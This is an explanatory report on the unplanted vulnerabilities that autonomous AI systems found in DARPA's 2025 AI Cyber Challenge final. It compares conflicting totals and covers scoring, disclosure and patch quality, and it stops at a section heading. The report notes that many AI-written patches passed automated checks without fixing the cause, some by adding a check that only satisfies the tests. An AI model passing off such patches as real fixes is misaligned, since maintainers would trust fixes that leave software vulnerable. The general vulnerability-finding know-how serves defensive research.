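# The real-world vulnerabilities found in the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (2025)

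## How the final worked and why it could turn up unknown flaws

In the summer of 2025, seven programs competed in the final of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's (DARPA's) AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), searching copies of real open-source software for security flaws without human help. They found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted. They also found flaws that nobody had planted, though sources differ on whether there were 18, 25 or 27.

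DARPA announced the competition in August 2023 and ran it with ARPA-H, the equivalent agency for health research. Teams were asked to build a cyber reasoning system (CRS), a program that reads source code, finds a vulnerability, proves that it is real and writes the fix. Hospitals and utilities depend on open-source software that volunteers often maintain, and it contains far more flaws than there are people to look for them. Forty-two teams entered. A semifinal in August 2024 left seven, and each received $2 million to improve its system over the next year, according to Trail of Bits (2025), a New York security company that was one of the seven.

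The scored round opened on 26 June 2025, the date set in DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), and was still running on 2 July, according to Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC’s scored round is underway!* (2025). *SoK*, by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed study of the final and puts the final's length at 142.7 hours, in seven phases. It draws on the organisers' own database, but its authors include members of three finalist teams and staff of Kudu Dynamics, the company that organised the competition. DEF CON 33, the hacker conference in Las Vegas, hosted only the announcement of the results, on 8 August.

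Team Atlanta won $4 million, Trail of Bits $3 million and Theori $1.5 million, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The scores below come from slides that DARPA's programme manager, Andrew Carney, showed at the conference in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*. The figures for spending on cloud computing and language models during the round are from Zhang and colleagues.

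| Team | System | Home base | Score | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Atlantis | Georgia Institute of Technology | 392.8 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | Buttercup | company, New York | 219.4 | $39,600 |
| Theori | RoboDuck | company, Austin | 210.7 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | FuzzingBrain | Texas A&M University | 153.7 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | Artiphishell | Arizona State University | 135.9 | $57,800 |
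| 42-b3yond-6ug | BugBuster | Northwestern University | 105.0 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | company, Minneapolis | 9.6 | $7,800 |

The ranking is a poor guide to which team was best at finding bugs. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to systems breaking down. Buttercup and RoboDuck all but stopped scoring after the third and fourth phases, probably because one challenge, built on the network analyser Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. A broken system finds no flaws, planted or not, so the list of unplanted flaws reflects luck in keeping systems running as well as skill.

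### Fuzzing, harnesses and sanitizers

Most of the searching relied on fuzzing, which means running a program on very many generated inputs to see which make it fail. For example, a hypothetical program might read picture files that each start with the length of a caption, followed by the caption itself. If the programmer set aside 16 bytes of memory for the caption and forgot to check the length, a malformed file with a 500-byte caption would make the program write 484 bytes into memory that belongs to something else.

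A fuzzer starts from a valid picture, repeatedly changes bytes more or less at random and runs the code on the result, keeping the variants that reach new parts of the code. Somebody has to write a harness, a small program that passes raw bytes to the part of the project under test, here the caption reader, and the fuzzer can't test code that no harness reaches.

The overflow may also go unnoticed, because the stray bytes can land somewhere harmless and the program keeps running. Testers therefore build a version of the program with a sanitizer, a checker that reports an out-of-bounds write as soon as it happens. The picture file that triggers the error report is a proof of vulnerability (PoV), because anyone can run it through the same harness and see the same failure.

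Google has done this for open-source projects since 2016 through a free service called OSS-Fuzz. The service has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's technical report. The final used the OSS-Fuzz format, so every scored challenge came with the kind of harnesses and build scripts the teams already knew. If the organisers wanted a project that was not yet in OSS-Fuzz, they added it.

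### One challenge from start to finish

The organisers took copies of real projects, such as the download tool curl and the Java library PDFBox, and usually added flaws to them. They added 63 flaws (DARPA first announced 70 and later corrected the figure). Most were new flaws modelled on old ones, so that they would not already be in a language model's training data. Only flaws in C and Java code counted.

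The competition server then sent the copy to the seven systems. Sixteen of the 48 scored challenges were full scans, in which the flaw could be anywhere in the code and the systems had 12 hours to find it. The other 32 were delta scans, in which the server also sent a code change and the systems had six hours to find any flaws that the change had introduced or exposed. Up to eight challenges ran at once. Under DARPA's rules, each team lost access to the cloud account it used for the round when the round opened, so nobody could restart a crashed component.

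Suppose the project contains the picture reader. A system builds it, finds the 500-byte caption and submits a file containing it, naming the harness and the sanitizer. The server replays the file, and if the failure recurs, the PoV counts. DARPA's standard was generous. It defined a vulnerability for scoring as one that "enables a harness-reachable crash", and no sanitizer had to be involved. *Two-year Recap*, by lkmidas (2025), a member of 42-b3yond-6ug, explains that running out of time or memory could count too. Scoring did not depend on whether an attacker could do anything useful with the crash.

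Next the system writes a patch. The server applies it, rebuilds the project and runs its ordinary tests to check that nothing else has broken. After the deadline, the organisers tested the patch against every PoV that they or any team had produced for the same flaw, and people reviewed it. For example, a patch that rejected only captions of exactly 500 bytes would stop the team's own PoV but fail against a rival's 600-byte one.

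A PoV earned 2τ points and a patch 6τ, where τ fell steadily from 1 to 0.5 over the life of the challenge:

τ = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time)

In a 12-hour scan, a PoV submitted after three hours has τ = 0.875 and earns 1.75 points. A patch submitted after six hours has τ = 0.75 and earns 4.5. A system that correctly pairs the two, in what the rules call a bundle, earns an extra half of their sum, for a total of 9.375 points, but a wrong pairing loses points. Systems could also earn up to a point for judging whether a warning from a code-analysis tool was true.

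The total for each challenge was then scaled by an accuracy multiplier, 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of submissions that were correct. If the system in the example had also sent three failed patches, half of its six submissions would have been correct, the multiplier would have been 0.9375, and its score would have dropped only to 8.79. A little guessing therefore lowered a score only slightly, but a lot of it could lower a score substantially. Theori lost 16.3 points this way and finished 8.7 behind Trail of Bits.

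### How the systems searched

Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models, and none used up either budget. All seven ran fuzzers in parallel and used language models to write patches, but they differed in how far they relied on models to find flaws. If the invented picture format also compressed its captions, random changes would almost always produce a file that the program rejects at once, but a model could read the source code, work out the format and write a short script to generate valid files with oversized captions. Zhang and colleagues, who examined each team's code, found that six systems used models to supply fuzzers with such starting inputs. Five also had models construct PoVs directly, and passed the results, including failed attempts, to the fuzzers to develop further. BugBuster and Lacrosse relied on fuzzing to produce PoVs. By contrast,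 about 90% of FuzzingBrain's PoVs came from direct model reasoning, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), a comparison based on interviews before the results. Most of the models were commercial ones released between 2024 and May 2025, though Team Atlanta also ran a version of the open model Llama that it had fine-tuned to find the code relevant to a patch, as Zhang and colleagues note. OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 recur in Carney's list of the three models each team used most.

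### Why unplanted flaws could appear

DARPA's earlier contest of this type, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014–2016, used simplified programs on an artificial platform, so a bug the organisers hadn't planted would have mattered to nobody. AIxCC used copies of software in actual use, including whatever mistakes its developers had left in it. The scored projects ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. A flaw in an untouched part of a copy may well exist upstream, in the project's own code, too. Each case still needs checking, because the organisers also added features to some copies, and an accidental bug in an added feature exists nowhere else.

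The organisers expected systems to find unplanted flaws, which DARPA calls zero-days (vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maintainers). Under the rules, a system could score for one if it produced a crash through a harness. Team Atlanta's system had already found an unknown flaw in the database SQLite during the semifinal.

Some challenges contained no planted flaw and served only as targets for unknown ones. Zhang and colleagues count eight of these, but the details they publish suggest at least nine. Seven projects in their table, including the encryption library OpenSSL and the medical-imaging program Dicoogle, have no planted flaws, and each supplied one full scan. Zhang and colleagues also mention delta scans of two other projects, libavif and Mongoose, with nothing planted in the change. Perhaps their count of eight covers only delta scans.

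DARPA barred teams from comparing a challenge with the public original to spot the organisers' edits. Their systems therefore had no permitted way to tell planted flaws from real ones and had to search for both in the same way. Theori's Tyler Nighswander said in a podcast episode, DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), that the team was surprised when runs on challenge problems also turned up "real security bugs that are relevant today".

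But the format also kept some real flaws out of the record. In a delta scan, an old bug that already crashed the unchanged code earned no points. Kim and colleagues report that Atlantis, the winning system, therefore checked each PoV against the unchanged version to make sure the crash was new. An old bug in any of the 32 delta-scan challenges would have failed that check, and Atlantis would have had no reason to report it. Flaws that no harness could reach could not score in any challenge, and the five challenges without harnesses were unscored.

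The tally of 63 flaws included a few genuine zero-days as well as planted flaws. These zero-days had surfaced while the organisers were preparing the challenges.

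## What was counted: 18, 25 or 27 findings

A finding in the final counts as a real zero-day only if the organisers did not plant it, it exists upstream, the maintainers did not know about it, it has not already been counted in another form, and an attacker could do some harm with it. None of the three published totals is based on all five tests.

### The three totals

DARPA announced its figure of 18 at DEF CON, about five weeks after the scored round ended. Carney noted on the slides that more information would follow once disclosure was complete, so the figure was provisional. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues counted 25 distinct flaws in 10 projects.

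The figure of 27 comes from *Hack to the Future*, Woeste's article for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body within the Linux Foundation. Woeste works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which OpenSSF brought in to close out the findings. OSTIF gave the list of candidates to a security company, Ada Logics, whose engineers reproduced all 27.

| Source | Date | Total | In C | In Java | What the total covers |
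|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | August 2025 | 18 | 6 | 12 | Flaws in the process of disclosure |
| Zhang and colleagues | February 2026 | 25 | 10 | 15 | Distinct flaws in the competition data |
| Woeste | 2026 | 27 | not given | not given | Candidate issues that Ada Logics reproduced |

The two later totals are not independent checks on the first. Kudu Dynamics, the organiser, contributed to the study by Zhang and colleagues and helped OSTIF confirm the findings, so all three totals probably come from the same crashes. Neither later source explains why its total differs from DARPA's.

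The study by Zhang and colleagues lists seven more real findings than DARPA's announcement did. These can't be the seven flaws that DARPA dropped when it corrected the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63. DARPA states that the number of planted flaws the systems had found stayed at 54, whereas it would have fallen to 47 if seven of those flaws had been moved to the list of real findings. The seven that DARPA dropped must therefore have been flaws that no system found.

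### The findings by project

Zhang and colleagues list their 25 findings with a short description of each fault, but withhold further details to avoid helping attackers. They also give the date of the newest upstream code in each of the organisers' copies.

| Project | Language | What it is | Copy dates from | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| curl | C | download tool | 9 December 2024 | heap buffer overflow, abort, segmentation fault |
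| systemd | C | service manager for Linux | 13 December 2024 | abort |
| shadowsocks-libev | C | encrypted proxy | 20 January 2025 | 3 signed integer overflows |
| Mongoose | C | small web server for devices | 2 February 2025 | memory leak |
| Wireshark | C | network analyser | 4 March 2025 | stack buffer overflow |
| Little CMS | C | colour management | 4 May 2025 | signed integer overflow |
| healthcare-data-harmonization | Java | converter for medical records | 2 June 2025 | stack overflow |
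| PDFBox | Java | PDF library | 11 June 2025 | 6 stack overflows, 2 out of memory, 1 class not found |
| HertzBeat | Java | server monitoring | 13 June 2025 | out of memory |
| POI | Java | library for Microsoft Office files | 17 June 2025 | 3 out of memory, 1 stack overflow |

More than half of the findings, 13 of 25, are in PDFBox and POI, two libraries that read documents.

The list can be matched to DARPA's totals by leaving out different kinds of findings in each language, but the match is weak evidence that DARPA counted this way. Leaving out the four signed integer overflows reduces the C findings to DARPA's six, and leaving out the three PDFBox findings from a delta scan reduces the Java findings to DARPA's 12. Neither rule works for both languages. Leaving out everything found in delta scans, for example, gives 12 in Java but seven in C. With 25 findings to choose from, it isn't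 hard to find some subset that fits.

The relation between 25 and 27 is also unclear. Woeste names six affected projects, all in the table, but they account for only 10 of the 25 findings. The table also includes PDFBox, POI, systemd and Wireshark, which Woeste does not list as affected. Elsewhere in the article, Woeste mentions POI as a project that does not regard failures of this type as security problems. The six may therefore be the projects that still had something to fix after Ada Logics finished checking, but this is a guess and does not explain the two additional findings.

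### Does the flaw exist upstream?

The three curl findings show how hard it can be to tell a real flaw from a by-product of the competition. All three come from one delta scan, in which the organisers had changed 657 lines of code. *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), a post by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes a curl task that added a new login method to the code for DICT, a protocol for looking up words in dictionaries. The added code contained a format-string flaw, which makes a program treat outside text as formatting instructions. The two planted flaws that Stenberg describes for this task match the two that Zhang and colleagues list for the delta scan.

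An attacker who can supply formatting instructions can make a program read or write memory in unexpected places, and how the program crashes depends on the input. Someone therefore had to check that the planted flaw had not caused the heap overflow, the abort or the segmentation fault.

Under the scoring rules, old bugs earned nothing in a delta scan, so a crash that scored had to depend on the organisers' change. That change might have made an old mistake in curl reachable, or it might have introduced the mistake, in which case no curl user ever ran the faulty code. The organisers may also have recorded old bugs that had earned no points.

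Woeste names curl among the affected projects, which is the best evidence that at least one of the three curl findings is real. In October 2025, Stenberg was still waiting for details of some of the scans. It is also unclear whether the three PDFBox findings from a delta scan are real, and Woeste does not name PDFBox.

### Did the maintainers already know?

DARPA's 18 includes one flaw that fails this test or nearly does. On the results slide, Carney marked one of the six C findings as a "replay" in systemd. According to DARPA's announcement, the maintainers found and patched one of the six in parallel, and this is evidently the same flaw. Under a strict definition, DARPA's total would be 17.

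DARPA does not say when the maintainers fixed the flaw. The organisers' copy of systemd was more than six months old when the final began, so the maintainers could have found the flaw in the spring, well before any competing system received the code. In that case, a competing system's independent discovery would still show that it could find a real flaw in systemd, but it would not have helped systemd's users.

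Other C findings could also have been fixed in updates that the organisers' copies lacked, because the C copies in the table were between seven weeks and six and a half months old. The Java copies were all less than four weeks old, which left little time for such fixes.

According to Woeste, OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the 27 issues, but the affected project's maintainers had not yet dealt with it.

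### When are two crashes one flaw?

The seven systems made 2,519 PoV submissions during the final, and Lacrosse sent more than 1,200 of them for a single planted flaw. Counting flaws from crashes requires deciding which crashes have the same cause, and there is no standard way to do this.

The planted flaws in shadowsocks-libev show why flaws are hard to count. The organisers counted five, all the same mistake on different lines of one large function that reads JSON configuration text. Several teams' systems grouped crashes by function and so failed to tell the five apart. Three systems submitted patches that covered flaws for which they had no PoV, because the mistake was the same each time. A maintainer who received such a patch might well describe it as a fix for one bug.

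The three unplanted findings in shadowsocks-libev are all signed integer overflows, and they could be three separate mistakes or one mistake repeated on three lines. The same uncertainty applies to PDFBox's six stack overflows. A PDF file can contain objects nested inside other objects, and a program often reads them with a function that calls itself once for each level. If one central function has no depth limit, several types of object could trigger the same failure and a single limit would fix them all, but six fixes might be necessary if each type has its own reading function. Zhang and colleagues describe the 25 findings as distinct but do not publish their locations, so outsiders cannot repeat the count.

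### What an attacker could do with the faults

A bug is any mistake in a program, and a vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use. At DEF CON, Carney suggested that a vulnerability is sometimes just a bug that someone has spent an unreasonable amount of time on, borrowing a line from the magician Teller about magic tricks.

This is a fair warning against dismissing a crash just because nobody has exploited it yet. But it also means that a crash alone doesn't establish a vulnerability, and teams in the final were rewarded for crashes. Carney's results slides still listed all 18 findings as vulnerabilities, and Kathleen Fisher, who directs the DARPA office responsible for information technology, called them "18 zero days" in DARPA's podcast. For the 25 findings, the type of fault gives some idea of what an attacker might be able to do.

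**Buffer overflows** (two, in curl and Wireshark) are the most worrying. If the program writes past the end of the reserved memory, as with the 500-byte caption, an attacker may be able to replace data the program relies on and sometimes take control of it. If it only reads past the end, it may reveal secrets. The sanitizer labels both cases the same way, so the list doesn't show which happened. Wireshark's overflow is on the stack, the area of memory where a program keeps track of which function to return to. Overwriting that record is a classic way to hijack a program, though modern compilers and operating systems have defences that make this harder.

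**Signed integer overflows** (four) occur when a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it. A 32-bit signed integer can hold at most 2,147,483,647. Adding one usually turns it into −2,147,483,648, although the C language does not guarantee this result. An overflow does little harm if the program only displays the number. If the program uses the number to decide how much memory to reserve, it may reserve far too little and then write past the end. The organisers planted this sequence of errors in Wireshark, but the descriptions of the four unplanted overflows include no second fault.

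**A segmentation fault** (one finding, in curl) means that the operating system stopped the program for trying to access memory it wasn't allowed to use. Often the program has tried to follow a null pointer, which points to nothing, and the attacker can only make it crash. If the attacker can choose the address, the flaw may be much more serious.

**Aborts** (two) are usually deliberate. The program detects an error, such as a negative value where there should never be one, and shuts itself down. An attacker can use this to stop the program but not normally to control it. **A memory leak** (one, in Mongoose) means that the program does not release memory it has finished using. An attacker could slowly exhaust a web server's memory by triggering the leak repeatedly, but a leak hardly matters in a tool that runs for two seconds.

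The Java findings are milder because Java checks every access to an array and raises an error if the program goes past the end, which rules out most of the memory corruption that makes C dangerous. The eight **stack overflows** happen when functions call one another so many times that the space for tracking the calls runs out, as with a PDF nested thousands of levels deep. Despite the name, they have little in common with Wireshark's stack buffer overflow. The six **out-of-memory** failures typically begin when a program tries to reserve memory for something enormous specified in a small file, such as a table with a billion rows. The single **class not found** error means Java could not load a piece of code it needed. Often the cause is a library missing from the installation, so the error may have more to do with how somebody built the test version than with PDFBox.

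So 17 of the 25 findings (the two aborts, the leak and all but one of the Java faults) can normally only stop a program or use up its memory. One malformed file could still take down a hospital server that reads uploaded documents, unless the program catches the error, rejects the file and keeps running.

Several of the planted Java flaws let an attacker run commands, write files outside the intended folder or make the server send requests to other machines, but none of the 15 unplanted Java findings is of that type.

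### Why team totals do not add up

All seven teams found at least one real flaw, but their own totals can't be added up to check the overall count, because that would count some flaws more than once. FuzzingBrain, for example, claims six zero-days on its website. It found two alone, one in C and one in Java, but other teams also found the remaining four.

The totals also cover different events. Team Atlanta reported six findings, three in C and three in Java, but one was the SQLite flaw from the 2024 semifinal. Without it, the team has five from the final, one fewer than FuzzingBrain. Yet Carney gave Team Atlanta the award for finding the most real-world flaws. Kim and colleagues put the number at four in the abstract of a later conference talk on the team's system. Perhaps the teams and DARPA used different versions of the list or merged related crashes differently.

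### Why the real findings have no success rate

The systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws, or 86%. DARPA originally counted 70, which made the rate 77%, and that older figure still appears, for example in CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*. DARPA gave no reason for the correction beyond a further review by the competition's administrator. The correction probably came some time after the conference, since DARPA still used 70 in its podcast on 22 September 2025.

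This rate combines the results of seven systems. Zhang and colleagues credit Team Atlanta with 43 correct PoVs after removing duplicates, the most of any team, but some of these were for real flaws rather than planted ones. The best system therefore found fewer than 43 of the 63 planted flaws, or less than 68%.

Nobody knows how many real, previously unknown flaws the harnesses could reach in these projects, so the share that the systems found can't be calculated. Finding 25 would be an excellent result if there were 30, but 25 would be only 1% of the total if there were 2,500.

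The challenges with no planted flaws do not help much. The detailed list from Zhang and colleagues includes 12 of them, seven full scans and five delta scans. Stenberg wondered whether one, a curl task with no flaws listed, was a trick question. Only HertzBeat and healthcare-data-harmonization produced real findings, one each. The other ten, including a full scan of OpenSSL, produced none. Either the harnesses could not reach any real flaws there, or the systems missed the ones within reach.

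The planted flaws may also have hidden real ones. In one PDFBox harness, a planted flaw that was easy to trigger made the program hang so often that the systems could not reach two other planted ones. Any real flaw in the same place as those two would have been just as hard to reach.

The total number of flaws, including those no team found, can be estimated from the overlap between teams' findings, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from the overlap between two catches. FuzzingBrain found six flaws, four of which other teams also found. If the full list has 25 entries, the other teams found 23 of them, and the standard estimate is 6 × 23 / 4, or about 35 flaws. With DARPA's list of 18, it is 6 × 16 / 4 = 24. But the method assumes that the two sets of findings are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. The seven systems used the same harnesses and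 similar fuzzers, so they tended to find the same easy flaws, which makes the estimate too low by an unknown amount. The estimate also leaves out every flaw that no harness could reach.

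## Disclosure and patching

Kudu Dynamics coordinated the reporting of crashes from the competition's database to the affected projects' developers, under DARPA's oversight, according to Zhang and colleagues. OSTIF chose Ada Logics for its experience with fuzzing and disclosure, and Ada Logics tried to reproduce each candidate before anyone reported it to a maintainer. The seven teams also met with OSTIF to help check individual findings. In several cases, according to Woeste, the maintainers also received a patch written by one of the competing systems.

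The competition server had already replayed every PoV, but on the organisers' modified copies of the projects, and maintainers need to know whether a flaw exists in their own code. Crashes can also be hard to reproduce. One of the flaws planted in systemd caused a crash only on the second run of the same input. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but competing systems that ran an input only once discarded valid PoVs. Ada Logics needed several rounds of testing to reproduce all 27 issues.

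### Why the checking came first

Woeste attributes this caution to the "low-quality reports plaguing open source maintainers today". In seconds, a language model can write a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist, and a volunteer may then need an hour to refute it. Better tools can also overwhelm a project. Stenberg mentions that the AI scanner ZeroPath had recently listed more than 600 potential issues in curl. Just reading through them at 20 minutes each would take at least 200 hours, or five working weeks.

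An input that reliably crashes the program removes most of this burden, because the maintainer can run it and see the failure. But it doesn't show that the failure matters, and several of the 27 later turned out not to matter.

On 8 August 2025, DARPA described the findings as "being responsibly disclosed", meaning that maintainers are told about a flaw privately and can fix it before the details become public. DARPA held back the competition data in the meantime because it included files that trigger the flaws. On 9 August, Trail of Bits noted that even the competitors hadn't yet received all the data. Carney planned to publish the challenges and data in October, "pending disclosure to maintainers".

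The organisers had expected the systems to find unplanted flaws, but don't seem to have settled in advance how to report them. In an OpenSSF podcast with Carney after the final, the host said they were "actually starting to figure out how to share the results with the upstream projects". According to Zhang and colleagues, all the findings had reached the maintainers by February 2026, six months after the announcement. Some remained unpatched, and the competition data had not yet been released.

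Woeste's account of the outcome came later still, at least eight months after the final. It has no clear date, but it mentions that OpenSSF had taken on OSS-CRS, a framework for running the competition's systems. OpenSSF did so in the second quarter of 2026, according to its press release (OpenSSF, 2026).

Holding back the data gave only partial protection during these months. DARPA released four of the seven systems as open source on the day of the announcement and planned to release the other three by 24 August. Anyone could download the programs that had found the flaws and run them on the same projects. Jeff Diecks of the Linux Foundation writes in his OpenSSF blog post introducing OSS-CRS that many of the systems depended on the competition's infrastructure and were difficult to reuse without it. But a capable attacker could have adapted them while the maintainers still didn't know what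 to fix.

### The view from curl

On 22 October 2025, almost 11 weeks after the announcement, Stenberg wrote on daniel.haxx.se about what the organisers had done with curl. Stenberg had to piece this together from a public website that gave only partial details of each challenge. The post covers five curl tasks. The last, task 44, was labelled "0 vulnerabilities" without explanation, and Stenberg wondered whether nobody had solved it or the website was wrong.

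According to the study by Zhang and colleagues, one of the five curl challenges was a delta scan with 51,469 changed lines across 1,132 files and no planted flaw. The systems apparently found nothing in it, since all three unplanted curl findings come from a different challenge.

Stenberg ended the post by saying that he still hadn't received details of some of the teams' scans of curl. Someone may still have reported the three findings, since he was writing about scan results in general and wouldn't have discussed an unfixed vulnerability in public. But curl is one of the most widely used programs, and Stenberg, its lead developer, often writes about AI-generated bug reports. If he was still waiting for results in late October, the maintainers of smaller projects had probably not heard much more.

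### What became of the 27

The projects had already fixed some of the 27 flaws by the time Ada Logics reproduced them, in some cases probably because the teams had shared their fuzzing harnesses. One was the bug that OSS-Fuzz had already found, and others fell outside the project's threat model, its statement of which failures it treats as security problems. Woeste doesn't say how many were already fixed or outside a threat model, so it's unclear how many of the 27 were both new to the maintainers and worth fixing.

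Woeste cites POI, the Office-file library, as an example of a project whose threat model ruled out findings. Its maintainers tell users to "Expect any type of Exception when processing documents". Java programs signal errors with exceptions, which the program that called the library can catch and then carry on. In effect, the maintainers say that a malformed spreadsheet may make the library fail, and that anyone who builds a service on it must prepare for this.

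This is a reasonable position for volunteers who maintain a reader for large, old and complicated file formats. A legitimate spreadsheet may need a lot of memory, so the library can't easily distinguish it from an attack. But the policy shifts the risk to developers who use the library, and one who has never read the threat model may build a service that a single malicious file can stop. The four POI findings illustrate this risk, since all of them involve running out of memory or stack space. Java classes these failures as errors rather than exceptions, so a program that catches only exceptions will miss them. POI's warning presumably covers them too, since Woeste treats them as ruled out.

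Woeste's main lesson is that systems should check each finding against the project's documentation before reporting it. The final rewarded reporting without this check, because any crash triggered through a harness could score. The organisers planted a flaw in POI that makes it reserve too much memory, the same type of failure as three of the unplanted findings. A system that followed POI's threat model might not have reported the planted flaw, and so lost the points for it.

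Outside a competition the incentives are better, but self-triage has its own risk. Many projects have no written threat model, and Woeste mentions tools in development that use language models to infer one from how data flows through the code. An incorrect threat model can cause a maintainer to waste an hour on a useless report, or cause the tool to discard a real vulnerability without anyone noticing.

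The most important gap in the record is what happened to Wireshark's stack buffer overflow, since Woeste doesn't list Wireshark among the affected projects. An update may have already fixed the overflow, as seems to have happened with the systemd flaw.

An outsider could normally settle such questions by looking up the flaw's CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Neither Woeste, nor Zhang and colleagues, nor DARPA's announcement gives any CVE numbers or links to fixes. Searching a project's change history for a fix of the right type wouldn't help much, because the published descriptions are as short as "out of memory" and don't say where the fault is in the code.

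### Three meanings of "patched"

A flaw may be called patched when a change passes the competition's tests, when the change fixes the flaw without breaking anything else, or when the maintainers adopt a fix. The published numbers for the real-world flaws are based only on the competition's tests.

DARPA announced, in fairly careful wording, that the teams had "provided 11 patches" for real flaws. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* reported instead that the teams had "patched 11" of 18 vulnerabilities, and a reader could easily conclude that 11 flaws had been fixed in software in use. In August 2025, most of the maintainers had probably not seen the patches.

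According to Carney's slides, all 11 patches were for Java code, and none of the six real flaws found in C had a patch. The systems could patch C, since the seven teams together earned about 340 points for C patches and 176 for Java patches. The competition had 40 planted flaws in C and 23 in Java. DARPA didn't explain why the real C flaws went unpatched.

The slides also list three of the 11 patches as "w/o PoV". Three systems, RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse, sometimes patched suspected flaws they had not managed to trigger. This was risky, so they delayed submitting these patches. RoboDuck waited at least 45 minutes, FuzzingBrain waited until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse submitted 30 minutes before the deadline. The organisers could still test such a patch if a rival had found a PoV for the same flaw, but otherwise they had no crash to test it against. Carney didn't say whether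 any team had found PoVs for the flaws that the three patches addressed.

Zhang and colleagues count patches for 12 of their 25 findings (48%). The systems patched 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found (80%). DARPA's announcement gives 68% as the share of "vulnerabilities identified" that were patched, but that figure is 43 out of all 63 planted flaws. The tests were probably also weaker for the real findings. For planted flaws, the organisers had their own PoVs as well as the teams', but for a flaw that nobody expected they would have had only the PoVs that teams submitted.

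### How often a passing patch is wrong

In the picture reader with the 16-byte caption, a patch could cut every caption to 15 characters. This would stop the overflow and pass every test with a short caption, but users would lose the end of any longer caption. Automatic checks would detect the loss only if somebody had written a test for long captions.

To measure how often patches pass automatic checks but are still wrong, Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two stand-alone patching agents, one of them taken from Team Atlanta's system. The Team Atlanta agent produced 57 patches that passed every automatic check, but manual review found that 26 of them (46%) were wrong. The other agent produced 53 such patches, of which 20 (38%) were wrong.

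Many of these patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for example by adding a fixed limit to a loop that should never have been infinite. Others introduced new bugs. One patch for the image library libavif stopped the crash but gave pictures the wrong colours at their edges. Another, for systemd, removed a line that released memory and so replaced the original flaw with a leak. Mongoose's build combines many source files into one large file, but the agents patched the original files listed in the crash reports and not the combined one.

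The competing systems mostly did better, though the comparison is rough. In the final, 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' counted as inaccurate. These figures include patches that failed to build and correct patches that duplicated another, so the share with a hidden mistake could be lower. None of Shellphish's patches counted as inaccurate. Its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting, which may have helped, but Zhang and colleagues think the mix of flaws it patched also helped. Theori and FuzzingBrain had accuracy rates of only 32% and 23%, mainly because their systems submitted bursts of invalid patches on one or two challenges.

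Error rates were similar in later work. Diecks reports that the OSS-CRS team reviewed 630 AI-written patches by hand and found that 20–40% were wrong despite passing all automated validation. OSS-CRS comes from the same Georgia Tech laboratory as many of the people who worked on the study of the final, so this isn't a fully independent check.

*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a 2026 study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password, tested newer models. It asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious vulnerabilities in software such as Chrome, the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. All six became public between March and May 2026, too recently for the models to have learned the official fixes in training. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change how the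 program behaved. Both models had a low success rate. They often closed some of the vulnerable paths but left others open, or added a check that passed the tests without fixing the cause.

Mierczuk and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, using only flaws whose official fixes were complicated and spread over several files, functions or code paths. Some of their prompts also gave the models incomplete or incorrect information. Language models did most of the grading, and people reviewed cases where two models disagreed. AI companies have since released stronger models, so the results are weak evidence about the best systems at the end of 2026. They do suggest that the weakness wasn't limited to the models of early 2025.

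Nobody has published a review of the patches for the real-world vulnerabilities. Most of the Java findings may need only a simple remedy, such as a limit on nesting in PDFs, which would make them easier to patch than the 1Password cases. But if the limit is too low, the library will reject valid documents, and a patching system that is given only the crash and the project's tests has little information for choosing the right limit.

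It is also unclear how many of the patches the maintainers adopted. Woeste writes that the systems "discovered and fixed" interesting findings but does not say how many patches were merged, and some projects that received a patch may have preferred to write their own fix. Woeste does give upstream figures for some of the bugs that teams found after the competition, but those bugs are separate from the 27, as are the 83 that Cybersecurity Dive reports from DARPA's later bonus programme.

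## What the findings show about AI capability

DARPA called the competition a "pivotal inflection point for cyber defense". The argument for this is roughly as follows. Seven programs worked for six days without human help and found flaws in widely used software that nobody had planted there. Google's fuzzers had been running on much of that software for years, apparently without finding most of these flaws. The main addition was the language model, which DARPA's 2016 contestants didn't have. So language models can find unknown flaws, and if they can do it in the 24 projects the organisers chose, they can probably do it in open-source software generally.

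Carney told Cybersecurity Dive in 2026 that DARPA had never expected "a technical miracle" that was also "economically feasible at the same time". Theori's Nighswander said that security assessments that used to take several people six months now take AI hours, often with better results. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly, Nighswander responded that "this is the world that we've been living in for a while now".

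Zhang and colleagues also write of a "pivotal inflection point", a phrase they apply to the 2016 contest as well. Their claim is easier to defend than one about cyber defence as a whole, because it covers only autonomous systems of this type.

### What people did and what the systems did

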